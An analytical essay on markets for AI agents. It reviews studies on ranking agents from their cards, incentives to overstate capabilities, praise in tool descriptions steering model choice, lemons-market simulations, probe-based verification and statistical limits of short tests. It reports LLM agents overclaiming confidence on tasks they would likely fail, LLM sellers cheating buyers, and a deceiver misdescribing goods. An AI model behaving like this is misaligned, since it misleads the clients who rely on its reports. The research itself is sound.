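| Ranking method | High-level tasks, NDCG@1 | High-level tasks, NDCG@5 | Executable queries, NDCG@5 |
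|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.00 | 48.27 | 50.98 |
| MiniLM-L12 v2 | 48.00 | 57.49 | 48.06 |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 53.92 | 61.97 | 64.36 |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 58.00 | 60.58 | 64.53 |
| RankGPT with GPT-5.2 | 66.00 | 64.66 | 64.57 |

Written descriptions carry some information. On high-level tasks, the best method scored 64.66 on NDCG@5, compared with 48.27 for random order, which is about a third of the way from random to perfect order. But a client usually hires one agent, and the descriptions helped much less in picking the top one. Five of the eleven methods scored below random order on NDCG@1, and only GPT-5.2 scored far above it. A newer model might predict results better from the same descriptions.

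In a separate test that searched the whole collection, adding usage examples to the searchable text improved most methods on executable queries. On high-level tasks, it improved only five of twelve methods when they were scored on their first 20 results.

### The probing test

The abstract of *AgentSearchBench* states that lightweight signals such as probing "can substantially improve ranking quality". To test probing, the researchers had a model write trial tasks for 100 of the high-level descriptions and ran the candidate agents on those tasks. The ranking methods then used the agents' responses as well as the text.

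| Ranking method | NDCG@5, text only | NDCG@5, with probing | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.40% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.46% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.56% |
| RankGPT with GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.69% |

These gains are small. The largest is less than one point on a 100-point scale, and the method that was best without probing got worse. Over a longer stretch of the list, all four methods improved, but by less than 0.7%. With 100 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

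Probes can still be useful. They helped most when the agents' responses differed clearly in quality. The ranking test uses only agents that had already done well, so it was a limited test of how well probes identify agents that can't do the work at all, which is what they should do best.

### Biases in the benchmark

GPT-5.2 wrote the tasks from the agents' documentation, so they probably share more wording with the descriptions than a real client's request would. This should make the descriptions look more useful than they are. Wu and colleagues also tried 200 queries from two outside benchmarks, one of very hard academic questions and one of financial research. For BM25, a keyword search, the share of top-ranked agents that solved the query fell from 32% to 4% on the academic benchmark and 6% on the financial one. For ToolRet, a search model trained on tools, it fell from 38% to 25% and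 24%. Some drop was inevitable because the outside queries are harder and may have no suitable agent, but the much steeper fall for keyword search suggests that shared wording had been helping it.

The preselection of candidates is harder to assess because it biases the results in both directions. Text matching chose which agents to run, so a capable agent with a poor description may never have been run, which hides some of the worst failures of text. But text matching also usefully narrowed thousands of agents to 20, and the ranking test doesn't measure that. The gap between 48.27 and 64.66 measures only what text adds among agents that have already passed both a text filter and a performance filter.

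The model judge is a smaller worry. On 500 runs, it agreed with three human annotators 96.67% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93, which is very high. But a judge and an annotator can both miss the same error. If a lease translated from Portuguese reads fluently in English, for example, both can miss a mistranslated clause unless one of them checks the Portuguese original.

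The benchmark's most questionable choice is its discount on undocumented abilities. When an agent solves a task that its documentation doesn't cover, the benchmark reduces its score, for example to 0.5. Wu and colleagues argue that such a success may be less reliable. This is a reasonable concern, because a developer who never promised an ability has no reason to preserve it in the next version. But the discount makes a score meant to measure performance depend partly on documentation, which favors methods that read documentation. Suppose one agent solves nine of ten tasks without documenting the ability, and another documents it and solves five. If each undocumented success counts half, the first agent scores 0.45 and the second 0.5. The benchmark's "correct" order then puts the weaker agent first, and a method that ranked the two by their actual results would lose points.

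## What a seller gains by overstating an agent's abilities

A developer who knows exactly how good an agent is may still overstate its abilities. Writing "98% accuracy" on a card takes no more effort than writing "80% accuracy". The client reads the claim before seeing any work, and the agent it chooses gets the fee. If the claim later turns out to be false, the developer may already have been paid.

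A false claim also takes no more effort when the task is hard. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* makes this point about agents' reports of finished work, noting that harder tasks take more effort to do, but claiming to have done them still takes little. The temptation to overclaim is therefore greatest on difficult work, where clients most need accurate information.

### When overstating pays

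The main thing that holds a seller back is the prospect of future business. Overstating pays if the margin on the extra jobs won before clients correct their opinion exceeds the discounted value of the jobs lost afterwards. Suppose a false claim wins x extra jobs a month for T months, after which the seller loses y jobs a month for good. If each job earns a margin m, and a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, overstating pays when

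m·x·(1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹) > m·y·(δᵀ + δᵀ⁺¹ + …)

which simplifies to x(1 − δᵀ) > y·δᵀ.

Suppose two agents translate leases, one well and one poorly. With accurate cards, the good one would win 20 jobs a month and the poor one 2. Either could win 50 a month by claiming 98% accuracy. Each job earns $5 regardless of quality, clients discover the overstatement after three months and never return, and the discount factor δ is 0.98.

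| | Good translator | Poor translator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra jobs a month for three months | 30 | 48 |
| Value of the extra jobs | $441 | $706 |
| Jobs a month lost afterwards | 20 | 2 |
| Value of the lost jobs | $4,706 | $471 |
| Net result of overstating | −$4,265 | +$235 |

The poor translator gains by overstating because it has little honest business to lose. The good translator would profit only if clients took more than two years to notice, or if it could escape its record by re-registering under a new name. If it re-registered and was back to 20 jobs a month after four months, it would lose only $365, which is less than it would gain by overstating.

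Overstating an AI agent's abilities is more attractive than this example suggests, for two reasons. An agent can work on hundreds of leases at once, so it can win many more jobs than a human translator before the first complaint. Some clients also never discover the overstatement, because they can't read Portuguese.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes a version of this problem in which the client knows that the agent may be bluffing. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success on a task is high or low, then reports one or the other. The client either does the task itself or pays the agent a fee smaller than the cost of doing so, which the agent keeps even if it fails. The client sees the agent's performance only if it hires the agent.

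In the two-period version of this game, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the client believed every report, it would blame failures on bad luck, so an agent could overstate its confidence without hurting its reputation for honesty. When the agent cares enough about the current fee, overstating its confidence is its only best response.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success, so it could not exaggerate by mistake. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss came from information the reports left out, which even a fully skeptical client could not recover.

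### How wording changes what a model picks

A seller's incentive to overstate an agent's abilities depends on whether clients respond to such claims. Experiments with software tools show that language models respond strongly, even to claims with almost no content.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 benchmark requests, each with one tool that could handle it. They added a copy of the tool with an edited description and let a model choose between the two, running each pair twice with the order swapped. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

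| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective and should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says it is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Says OpenAI trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Says over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All six edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The first edit worked on all ten models in a wider comparison, and it worked best on o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. The two tools were identical, so the edits shifted business from one provider to another without making the user worse off.

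In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise can also steer a model to a worse tool. The main experiments used two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, which had to call one of two tools. The praise contained no checkable claim (for example, "A world-class weather forecast tool"). Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. On applications Wang had set aside for a final check, the gains were 35 and 31 percentage points. A specification that a client could verify, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, helped no more than a single superlative.

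Praise led the models to overlook some shortcomings but not others. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the region or language the task needed. But when the weaker tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted files up to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

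For the lease translator, this suggests that a client's model would probably detect that a card covers only Spanish, but might well miss a ten-page limit when the contract is ninety pages long.

Sales language sways some models more than others. In an earlier, exploratory study by Wang, a sales-heavy description beat a neutral one in 95% of trials with DeepSeek-V3 but 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label weakened the effect in four of the five models. Warning the model that some tools were commercial partners made a clear difference only for Claude.

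Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, changed one part of a tool's listing at a time. They tested five models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five tasks such as sending an email. Models often picked a tool more when a fuller description explained its inputs or outputs, so developers can gain from honest documentation as well as from praise. Changes to the parameter schema, the list of inputs a tool accepts, had the largest and most consistent effects. When an email tool's address field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the tool's share of picks fell to 10% or less in every model.

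An explicit requirement could override even a model's strong preference for the first tool listed. When the request included copying in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time. A client can therefore protect itself somewhat by stating exactly what the job requires, as long as the listings are truthful.

Wang also explains why a developer would add praise even if everyone else does. Suppose two equal tools each get half the picks, and praise multiplies a tool's odds by 23, the estimate for nano. If one developer adds praise, its share rises to 23/24, or 96%. If the other follows, both return to half, with longer descriptions and no gain. If either then dropped the praise alone, its share would fall to 4%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and little discourages developers from adding praise, since a sentence of it takes almost no effort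 to write.

### From tools to agents

These three studies tested tools rather than agents, and none included the strongest models of late 2026. The effect probably runs in the same direction for agents, because clients often choose them in much the same way. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes systems, including ones from Google and AWS, in which a language model compares a task with the text of the agents' cards. *SSR* (2026) proposes a search layer that narrows a registry to a short list, but a language model still makes the final choice from the cards.

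The size of the effect is harder to generalize from tools to agents. An A2A card has no parameter schema like a tool's, so a model choosing between agents has less structured information and might rely more on the prose. But a client may choose more carefully for a ninety-page contract than for a weather lookup, and it may already have its own record of the agents.

In the closest experiment on agents, *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), language-model agents chose partners by described personality while the experimenters controlled for capability. The agents mostly chose a few personalities and almost never chose the agreeable, extraverted or balanced ones. Descriptions can therefore determine which agent gets the work even when they don't mention ability, but the experiment didn't test claims about ability, such as 98% accuracy.

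### Akerlof's market for lemons

If clients can't tell accurate claims from false ones, the false claims may also hurt honest sellers. The economist George Akerlof made this argument in 1970 about markets where buyers can't judge quality, using bad used cars ("lemons") as an example. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies it to agent cards.

Suppose half of the lease translators succeed 92% of the time and the other half 55%, and a correct translation is worth $10 to a client. A client who could tell them apart would pay up to $9.20 for a good one and $5.50 for a poor one, but a client who can't will pay at most the average, $7.35. If a good translator costs $8 per lease to run, its developer withdraws it. Only the poor ones remain, and the price falls to $5.50. With many levels of quality, this can happen repeatedly, because each time the best remaining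 sellers leave, the average falls and the next best have a reason to leave too.

Good sellers don't always leave the market. If the good translator cost $7 to run, its developer would stay at a price of $7.35. But Mittal points out that quality can also fall because a developer who spends money to make an agent more reliable gets the same price as one who doesn't, so in the model nobody spends it. Mittal's simulation shows the same collapse, but it uses no language models and Mittal chose the success rates and costs, so it illustrates the theory without testing it.

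The result depends on clients never learning which translators are good. Repeat business weakens that assumption, because a law firm that sends leases every week can drop a translator that keeps making errors. Cheap trials also weaken it, and clients can test translators on a larger scale than most people can test used cars. Suppose a client sends each translator ten sample leases and hires only those that get at least eight right. A translator with a 92% success rate passes 96% of the time, and one with a 55% rate passes only 10% of the time.

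But both remedies require someone who can judge a translation, and a bad clause may not matter until a dispute years later. A developer can also change an agent's model after the trial, whereas a used car is the same car after the sale. Mittal's own remedy, which combines tests with lasting reputations, works only when keeping up a false claim costs more than the claim brings in. Mittal accepts that some markets may never meet this condition.

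Clients can also ask questions before they pay. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for restaurant orders and building work, customers' agents could search for businesses and message them. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. This worked for facts such as prices and outdoor seating. Asking a translator for its success rate would be less useful, because the seller that wrote the card also supplies the answer.

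Akerlof's argument also assumes that sellers know their own quality. Many agents overestimate their own abilities, and their developers may have no test results. Mittal describes the typical wrong answer as an honest mistake, yet assumes in the formal model that providers know exactly how reliable they are. A developer who mistakes a poor agent for a good one will overstate its abilities even without an incentive, and a penalty for lying won't deter a developer who believes the claim.

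### Simulated markets

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built a lemons market with language models as buyers and sellers. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers. One deceiver controlled some of the sellers and described poor cars as better ones. It took less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three sellers, and only 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, when it controlled nine of the twelve.

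The buyers resisted most of the false descriptions, but partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six. Reputation scores clearly separated honest sellers from deceptive ones, but the buyers did not use them consistently. In a test with six deceptive sellers, telling buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its description cut the deceiver's share by roughly 30%.

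Mittal also predicts that sellers won't invest in quality. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated labor market. In each round, language-model agents either bid for jobs or trained to improve a skill. Clients saw the agents' prices and reputations but not their skills. Agents trained less under flat fees than when their pay depended on the quality of their work. Across several versions of the market, performance pay raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale, although its effect on training was less consistent.

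The agents in this market could not declare their skills, so the market doesn't test what a seller gains by overstating them. It suggests that reputation alone may give sellers too little reason to improve.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market where buyers don't know which service they need but sellers do. GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability. An expensive treatment fixed both kinds and a cheap one fixed only minor problems, so a seller could profit by charging the high price and giving the cheap treatment.

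When the game lasted one round, buyers avoided the sellers completely unless a rule forced sellers to fix the problem or sellers were instructed to maximize everyone's payoff. Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market, but sellers kept cheating.

Erlei and Meub then let buyers recognize sellers from one round to the next, so that each seller could build a reputation with each buyer. The table shows the buyers' total income over the 16 rounds. If they had all stayed out of the market, they would have earned $102.

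| Sellers' instructions | Sellers anonymous | Sellers recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| No stated objective | $103 | $184 |
| Maximize own payoff | $160 | $55 |

Reputation also had mixed effects on honesty. When sellers had no stated objective, letting buyers recognize them reduced the share of serious problems that received the cheap treatment from nearly 100% to 87%. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff cheated in this way every time, with or without reputation. Sellers told to care about fairness gave more unnecessary expensive treatments when reputation was present.

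The likely reason is that buyers paid attention mainly to price and kept returning to cheap sellers that had cheated them. In terms of the earlier condition, y was close to zero, because sellers that cheated lost almost no later business. In an earlier experiment with human players, reputation reduced the rate of overcharging from 79% to 62%.

These results come from one model. Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, while a registry can show a new client what hundreds of others experienced. The sellers also advertised only prices, so they were dishonest in the work they did rather than in how they described their abilities.

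None of these simulations measures how often developers overstate their agents' abilities on a real registry. The real-market evidence that Erlei and Meub cite is about human sellers. Two decades of field studies, including work on taxi rides and car repairs, found that sellers who know more than their customers often overcharge them or leave the problem unsolved. Those sellers faced much the same temptation as an agent's developer, but their customers were people, who may notice and punish bad service differently than a language model would.

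### When declaring less pays

Sometimes a seller gains by declaring less than its agent can do. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyze, the client learns nothing about an agent it doesn't hire. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence and losing the job. That report is honest, but the same motive can lead an agent to turn down work it would probably do well, because the client would see it if it failed.

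A low report can also make an agent look honest, and so may help it win the next job, because agents that act only to earn the fee tend to report high. In the two-period game, an agent understates a high chance of success only if the client initially thinks it is probably not honest. It has no reason to understate if the client hires only after high reports, because it would lose the fee. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested overstated its confidence in nearly every situation, so that model, at least, was much more prone to overstating than understating.

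Developers could have a similar motive when they write cards. Suppose the lease translator succeeds on 95% of short notices and 70% of long contracts, and receives equal numbers of each. Its recorded success rate would be 82.5%. If the developer lists only short notices, the rate rises to 95%, which may attract enough extra notices to make up for the lost contracts. This is closer to specialization than to deception, and clients with short notices lose nothing. But a client with a long contract may end up with a worse translator, because the card doesn't show that this one can translate long contracts too.

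## Testing claims before an agent is listed

Before listing an agent, a registry operator can check the capabilities its developer declares by sending it test tasks, called probes, and grading the results. Registration checks often don't include this step. The acceptance test in *OpenAgenet* covers signatures, duplicate submissions and error responses, so an agent declared as a Portuguese translator could pass it without being able to read Portuguese.

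To test an agent's ability, the operator derives probes from its card, runs them, scores the answers, and then lists, restricts or rejects the agent.

### Deriving probes from the card

*Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes measuring how much of a skill's written instructions a set of tests exercises. It splits the text into separate constraints, each with a condition and an expected behavior, and ignores background and purely descriptive examples. The lease translator's card yields only about two constraints: the agent should return an English lease when given a Portuguese one, and the result should be ready for signature. The operator has to decide whether a fair test also includes scanned pages, handwritten amendments and ninety-page contracts.

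In regulated industries, operators can also base tests on the industry's rules. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate tests from a structured description of these rules. Each regulation produces at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should catch a violation. For a numerical threshold, such as a $10,000 reporting limit, they add cases just above and just below it. In a pilot, these tests covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for tests built around imagined users. They also covered more than tests written by a model that was simply prompted to write them, but that difference could have been due to chance. Even the best method missed more than half of the requirements.

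### AgentTrust

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that reads an agent's card, writes probes based on it and scores the agent's behavior. The example is a weather agent whose one declared skill is looking up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust sends it three kinds of probe, which would also work for the lease translator.

| Probe | Weather agent | Lease translator | Correct response |
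|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Give the weather in Paris | Translate a Portuguese lease into English | Do the task |
| Out-of-scope | Schedule a meeting | Book a flight to Lisbon | Refuse |
| Near-miss | Give last winter's snowfall in Boston | Translate a Portuguese lease into French | Refuse |

Red Hat found that violations cluster around near-miss requests, whose wording resembles the agent's real work. *SkillCT* (2026), a benchmark for packaged skills, uses similar requests and adds some that are unsafe or impossibly large. The translator, for example, might receive a thousand leases in one message.

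AgentTrust then uses a language model as a judge to rate the text of each answer from 0 to 1, with different criteria for each kind of probe. If the operator can see inside the agent, AgentTrust also retrieves and scores the record of the agent's tool calls. The tools the agent uses on in-scope probes become its normal pattern, and the judge checks whether each tool fits a declared skill. The record can lower the text score but not raise it.

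| What the record of tool calls shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The text score stands |
| A declared tool used on an out-of-scope request | The probe's score is halved |
| An in-scope answer without the usual tool | The probe scores zero |
| An undeclared tool | The agent's entire trust score becomes zero |

If someone asks the weather agent for hiking trails near Denver, and it calls its weather tool and recommends some trails, it loses half its score on that probe. If someone asks about today's weather in Tokyo, and it makes general remarks about the climate without looking anything up, it scores zero. It can also politely refuse a request after calling tools that its card doesn't mention. That refusal would score well on text alone, because the violation appears only in the record.

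A record of an agent's steps can reveal faults that its final reply doesn't show. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed exactly the same, for instance when the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. A judge model that saw only the request and reply couldn't distinguish these runs from the correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 correct runs. But it missed 41 of 50 cases in which the agent added an unfounded promise to its reply.

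An operator often can't get this record. A company can log the tool calls of agents that run on its own systems, but an agent on a developer's server normally returns only its answer. The developer could supply the logs, but could edit them first.

AgentTrust tests whether an agent keeps to its declared scope, not how well it does the work. A lease translator could accept every Portuguese lease, refuse everything else, use only declared tools and still confuse the landlord with the tenant. A translator that produced an excellent French version of a lease would lose points for going beyond its card. This penalty makes sense if the operator worries about agents exceeding their authority, but a client choosing a translator also needs the translations themselves to be graded.

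### Listing, restricting or rejecting the agent

Tuan and Sanyal approve an agent that passes at least 95% of its tests. They give conditional approval to one that passes at least 80%, with human review of its work, and reject the rest. A registry could also restrict an agent by narrowing its entry, for example by listing the translator only for short notices.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) extends such decisions beyond the first listing, using a system built on Amazon's AgentCore platform. Clients' searches return only published agents, and every agent starts as an unpublished draft. To be approved, it must score at least 0.90 for both correctness and tool use and at least 0.70 for helpfulness, and it must meet limits on delay and harmful output. The registry publishes it only after it has continued to meet these standards and a person has signed off. If a published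 agent's scores later fall too low, or a better version replaces it, the registry marks it as deprecated, so new clients can no longer find it, and eventually retires it.

Kang and Wang tested six agents that answered questions about employment and compliance. The agents used three models, each deployed in two ways, and each agent received five prompts. The registry published the four agents built on Claude models but held back the two built on Amazon's Nova Pro. Nova Pro scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but only 0.22 in longer conversations. AgentTrust, which tests only single exchanges, could miss a weakness like this.

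The trial's results also wrongly mark one Nova Pro agent as having passed the 0.90 requirement for correctness, when it scored 0.80. Kang and Wang only simulated a demotion, and they backdated records to test the detection of overdue evaluations. The study shows that a registry can tie listing to test scores on a commercial platform, but it doesn't test whether the published agents later did better work for clients.

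### Interviewing agents during a search

A registry can also question agents after listing them, when a client searches. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight working A2A agents, in four pairs with similar abilities. They wrote 24 queries that more than one agent could plausibly handle and chose one correct agent for each. The system first used a text search of the agents' cards to pick candidates, then interviewed the leading ones to check whether their abilities matched the request.

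| | Best text search | Text search plus interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent ranked first | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Correct agent in the top three | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Time per query | 0.57 seconds | 101 seconds |

The interviews made the first choice worse and improved the top three by less than one query out of 24, while the search took almost 180 times as long. With so few queries, neither change in accuracy is strong evidence for or against interviews in general. The result is consistent with AgentSearchBench's probing test, in which trial tasks barely improved the rankings.

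An interview may add little because the agent's answers are still claims about itself. Pautsch and colleagues report that agents misrepresented their capabilities, which was a weakness in their evaluation. Their measure of success may also underrate interviews. They decided which agents were correct based on each agent's intended role, without checking which did the task best, so some choices counted as wrong might have served the client well.

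### What twenty passes prove

Passing a short test proves surprisingly little about an agent's failure rate. If an agent fails a fraction f of tasks, its chance of passing n independent probes is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For smaller samples it is somewhat too pessimistic, as the table shows.

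| Probes, all passed | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

An agent that passes 20 out of 20 probes could still fail about one task in seven. An agent that passes all five prompts, the number in Kang and Wang's first round, could fail almost half the time.

The bound is even looser for a mixed test like AgentTrust's. If only eight of the 20 probes are leases to translate, the bound on translation failures is 31%, because the other 12, such as checking that the agent refuses to book a flight, don't measure translation skill.

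A single failure raises the bound a lot. An agent that passes 19 probes out of 20 has a 95% pass rate, enough for approval under Tuan and Sanyal's rule. But the exact upper bound on its failure rate is about 22%, so its true success rate could be 78%, low enough for rejection. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at a more lenient 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

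Short tests are much better at catching bad agents than at confirming good ones. A translator that succeeds 55% of the time, for example, has almost no chance of passing 20 probes in a row. Longer tests are affordable when a model can do the grading. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 passes without a failure. At about 10 cents per prompt, based on Kang and Wang's figures, grading them would cost about $6, plus the cost of running the agent. Grading would be far more expensive if it required an expert, such as a lawyer to read 59 leases.

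Developers can also resubmit an agent until it passes. A translator that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20 probes in one test, but a 73% chance of passing at least one of ten tests with fresh probes. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated repeated submissions to registries of packaged skills, where the test compares an agent's results with and without the skill. A useless skill passed at least once in 20 submissions 42.4% of the time. When the registry demanded stronger evidence at each new attempt, this fell to 2.4%. The correction works only if the registry recognizes the resubmissions as the same skill, which a developer can prevent by using a new identity.

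### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

A model that grades an agent may misread the task the same way the agent did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how short texts relate to each other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

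k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and ordinary language models tended to make errors on the same items.

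The best available remedy is to let ordinary code check whatever it can. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge. For a translated lease, code could check dates, rents and names. A human translator could also record in advance which party has each duty, giving the judge an answer key. Deciding whether the English is fit to sign still requires judgment, so the operator should have people grade a sample and use it to estimate the judge's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends making a separate estimate for each pairing of judge and tested model.

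### Tests that developers can prepare for

If the probes are public, a developer can train an agent on them or store the answers. Chettupalli and Dingari prevent this by generating the test after the developer submits the skill. The registry first records a digital fingerprint of the skill. The examiner then commits to a secret number, and a program later combines it with a public random number generated after the commitment. The result determines the test questions, so the developer can't prepare for them and the examiner can't pick easy ones.

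In one test, a planted skill contained the answers to 300 public examples. On 191 new questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 12 right with the skill and 12 without it. Testing on new questions requires a program that can generate them, and a developer who copies that program's logic into a skill can still gain an advantage. The method also assumes that the examiner doesn't leak the secret.

The developer of a remote agent might recognize the registry's probes and send them to a better model than clients get. The registry operator can make the probes harder to recognize by sending them from ordinary client accounts and making them look like normal orders.

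### Tasks unlike the client's

Like a declared success rate, the 3/n bound applies only to the mix of tasks tested. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability relative to a given mix of tasks. The bound also requires independent probes, and twenty versions of the same short notice are not independent.

Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test set of English names would not have exposed the fault.

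A registry can test each kind of task separately and publish the separate results, so that a client whose work is 80% long contracts can weight them accordingly. But this needs many more probes. Dividing 20 probes among four kinds of task leaves five for each, and even if the agent passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for each kind is 45%. Getting every bound below 5% would take 236 probes without a failure. The operator could also draw probes from clients' past requests, with their permission, so that the test matches the work clients send.

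### Results that expire

*AgentHub* ties each piece of evidence to a particular version of an agent, because agents can change after a test. It also records how the tester produced the evidence, so that others can repeat the test. A registry could publish the same information as a signed claim or, if clients can use it, through ERC-8004's Validation Registry.

A tool's responses can change even when its version number doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real software tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses, even though the researchers had kept each tool at the same version number.

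Kang and Wang require a new evaluation of each agent every seven days. They put the cost of grading at $2.10 per agent per month, for four rounds of five prompts. The operator can combine the rounds into one 20-prompt test only if the agent hasn't changed between them, which is what the retests are supposed to check.

*ProbeID* describes a way to check for changes with less work. When the registry admits a tool, it stores the tool's responses to a large set of probes. Later it secretly picks some of those probes at random, sends them again and compares the new responses with the stored ones. This detects only changes that affect responses to the stored probes. In one experiment, two altered tools passed every time because none of the probes triggered the altered behavior. The method also works best when a tool gives the same response to the same request. A translator may word the same lease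 differently each time without getting worse, so the operator would have to grade the new translations, which would take about as much work as the original test.

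## How task results replace the declared score

Clients' orders can replace much of the repeated testing. Every translated lease that a client accepts or rejects is new evidence about the translator, and it comes from the kind of work clients actually send. Kang and Wang's registry, for example, grades a sample of each agent's live traffic and records the scores in the agent's entry. If the developer also declared a score at registration, the registry needs a rule for combining it with the graded scores.

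In the 2000s, researchers on web services (programs that other programs call over the internet) addressed the same problem by proposing registries that compared the quality a provider advertised, such as response time, with the quality it delivered. A monitor can measure response time automatically, but someone has to judge a translation. The rules in this section take such judgments as input and assume they are honest.

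### A skill vector that task scores revise

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a blockchain-based design in which each agent registers a self-assessed skill vector, a list of scores between 0 and 1 for the skills in a shared vocabulary. After a task, the agent receives a performance score for each skill the task required, and the system updates the vector:

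wᵢₖᵗ⁺¹ = μ · wᵢₖᵗ + (1 − μ) · sᵢₖᵗ

Here wᵢₖᵗ is agent i's current score for skill k, sᵢₖᵗ is its performance on that skill in the latest task, and μ is the fraction of the old score that carries over. Suppose μ is 0.9 and the lease translator declares 0.95 for translation. If its performance on its first task is 0, its score drops to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Skills that the task didn't require keep their old scores, so nothing corrects a false claim about a skill that no client asks for.

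Each agent also has a separate reputation score, which covers all its work and starts at 0.5 in the experiments:

ρᵢᵗ⁺¹ = λ · ρᵢᵗ + (1 − λ) · Sᵢᵗ

Sᵢᵗ is a weighted average of quality and punctuality on the latest task, and λ plays the same role as μ. To assign a task, the system takes a weighted sum of each agent's average score on the required skills and its reputation, then subtracts a penalty for work it already has. Agents with higher totals are more likely to get the task.

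Qi and colleagues simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds, with five household tasks in each round. The success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last. This looks like evidence that task results improved the choice of agents, but the simulator calculated each agent's chance of success from the system's own skill scores:

chance of success = η · match · (1 − ζ · workload)

The match is the overlap between the skills the task requires and those for which the agent's registered score is at least 0.4, and η and ζ are constants. An agent that falsely claimed a skill would have been just as likely to succeed as one that had it. Because no claim in the experiment could be false, the experiment can't show whether the update rule corrects overstated claims.

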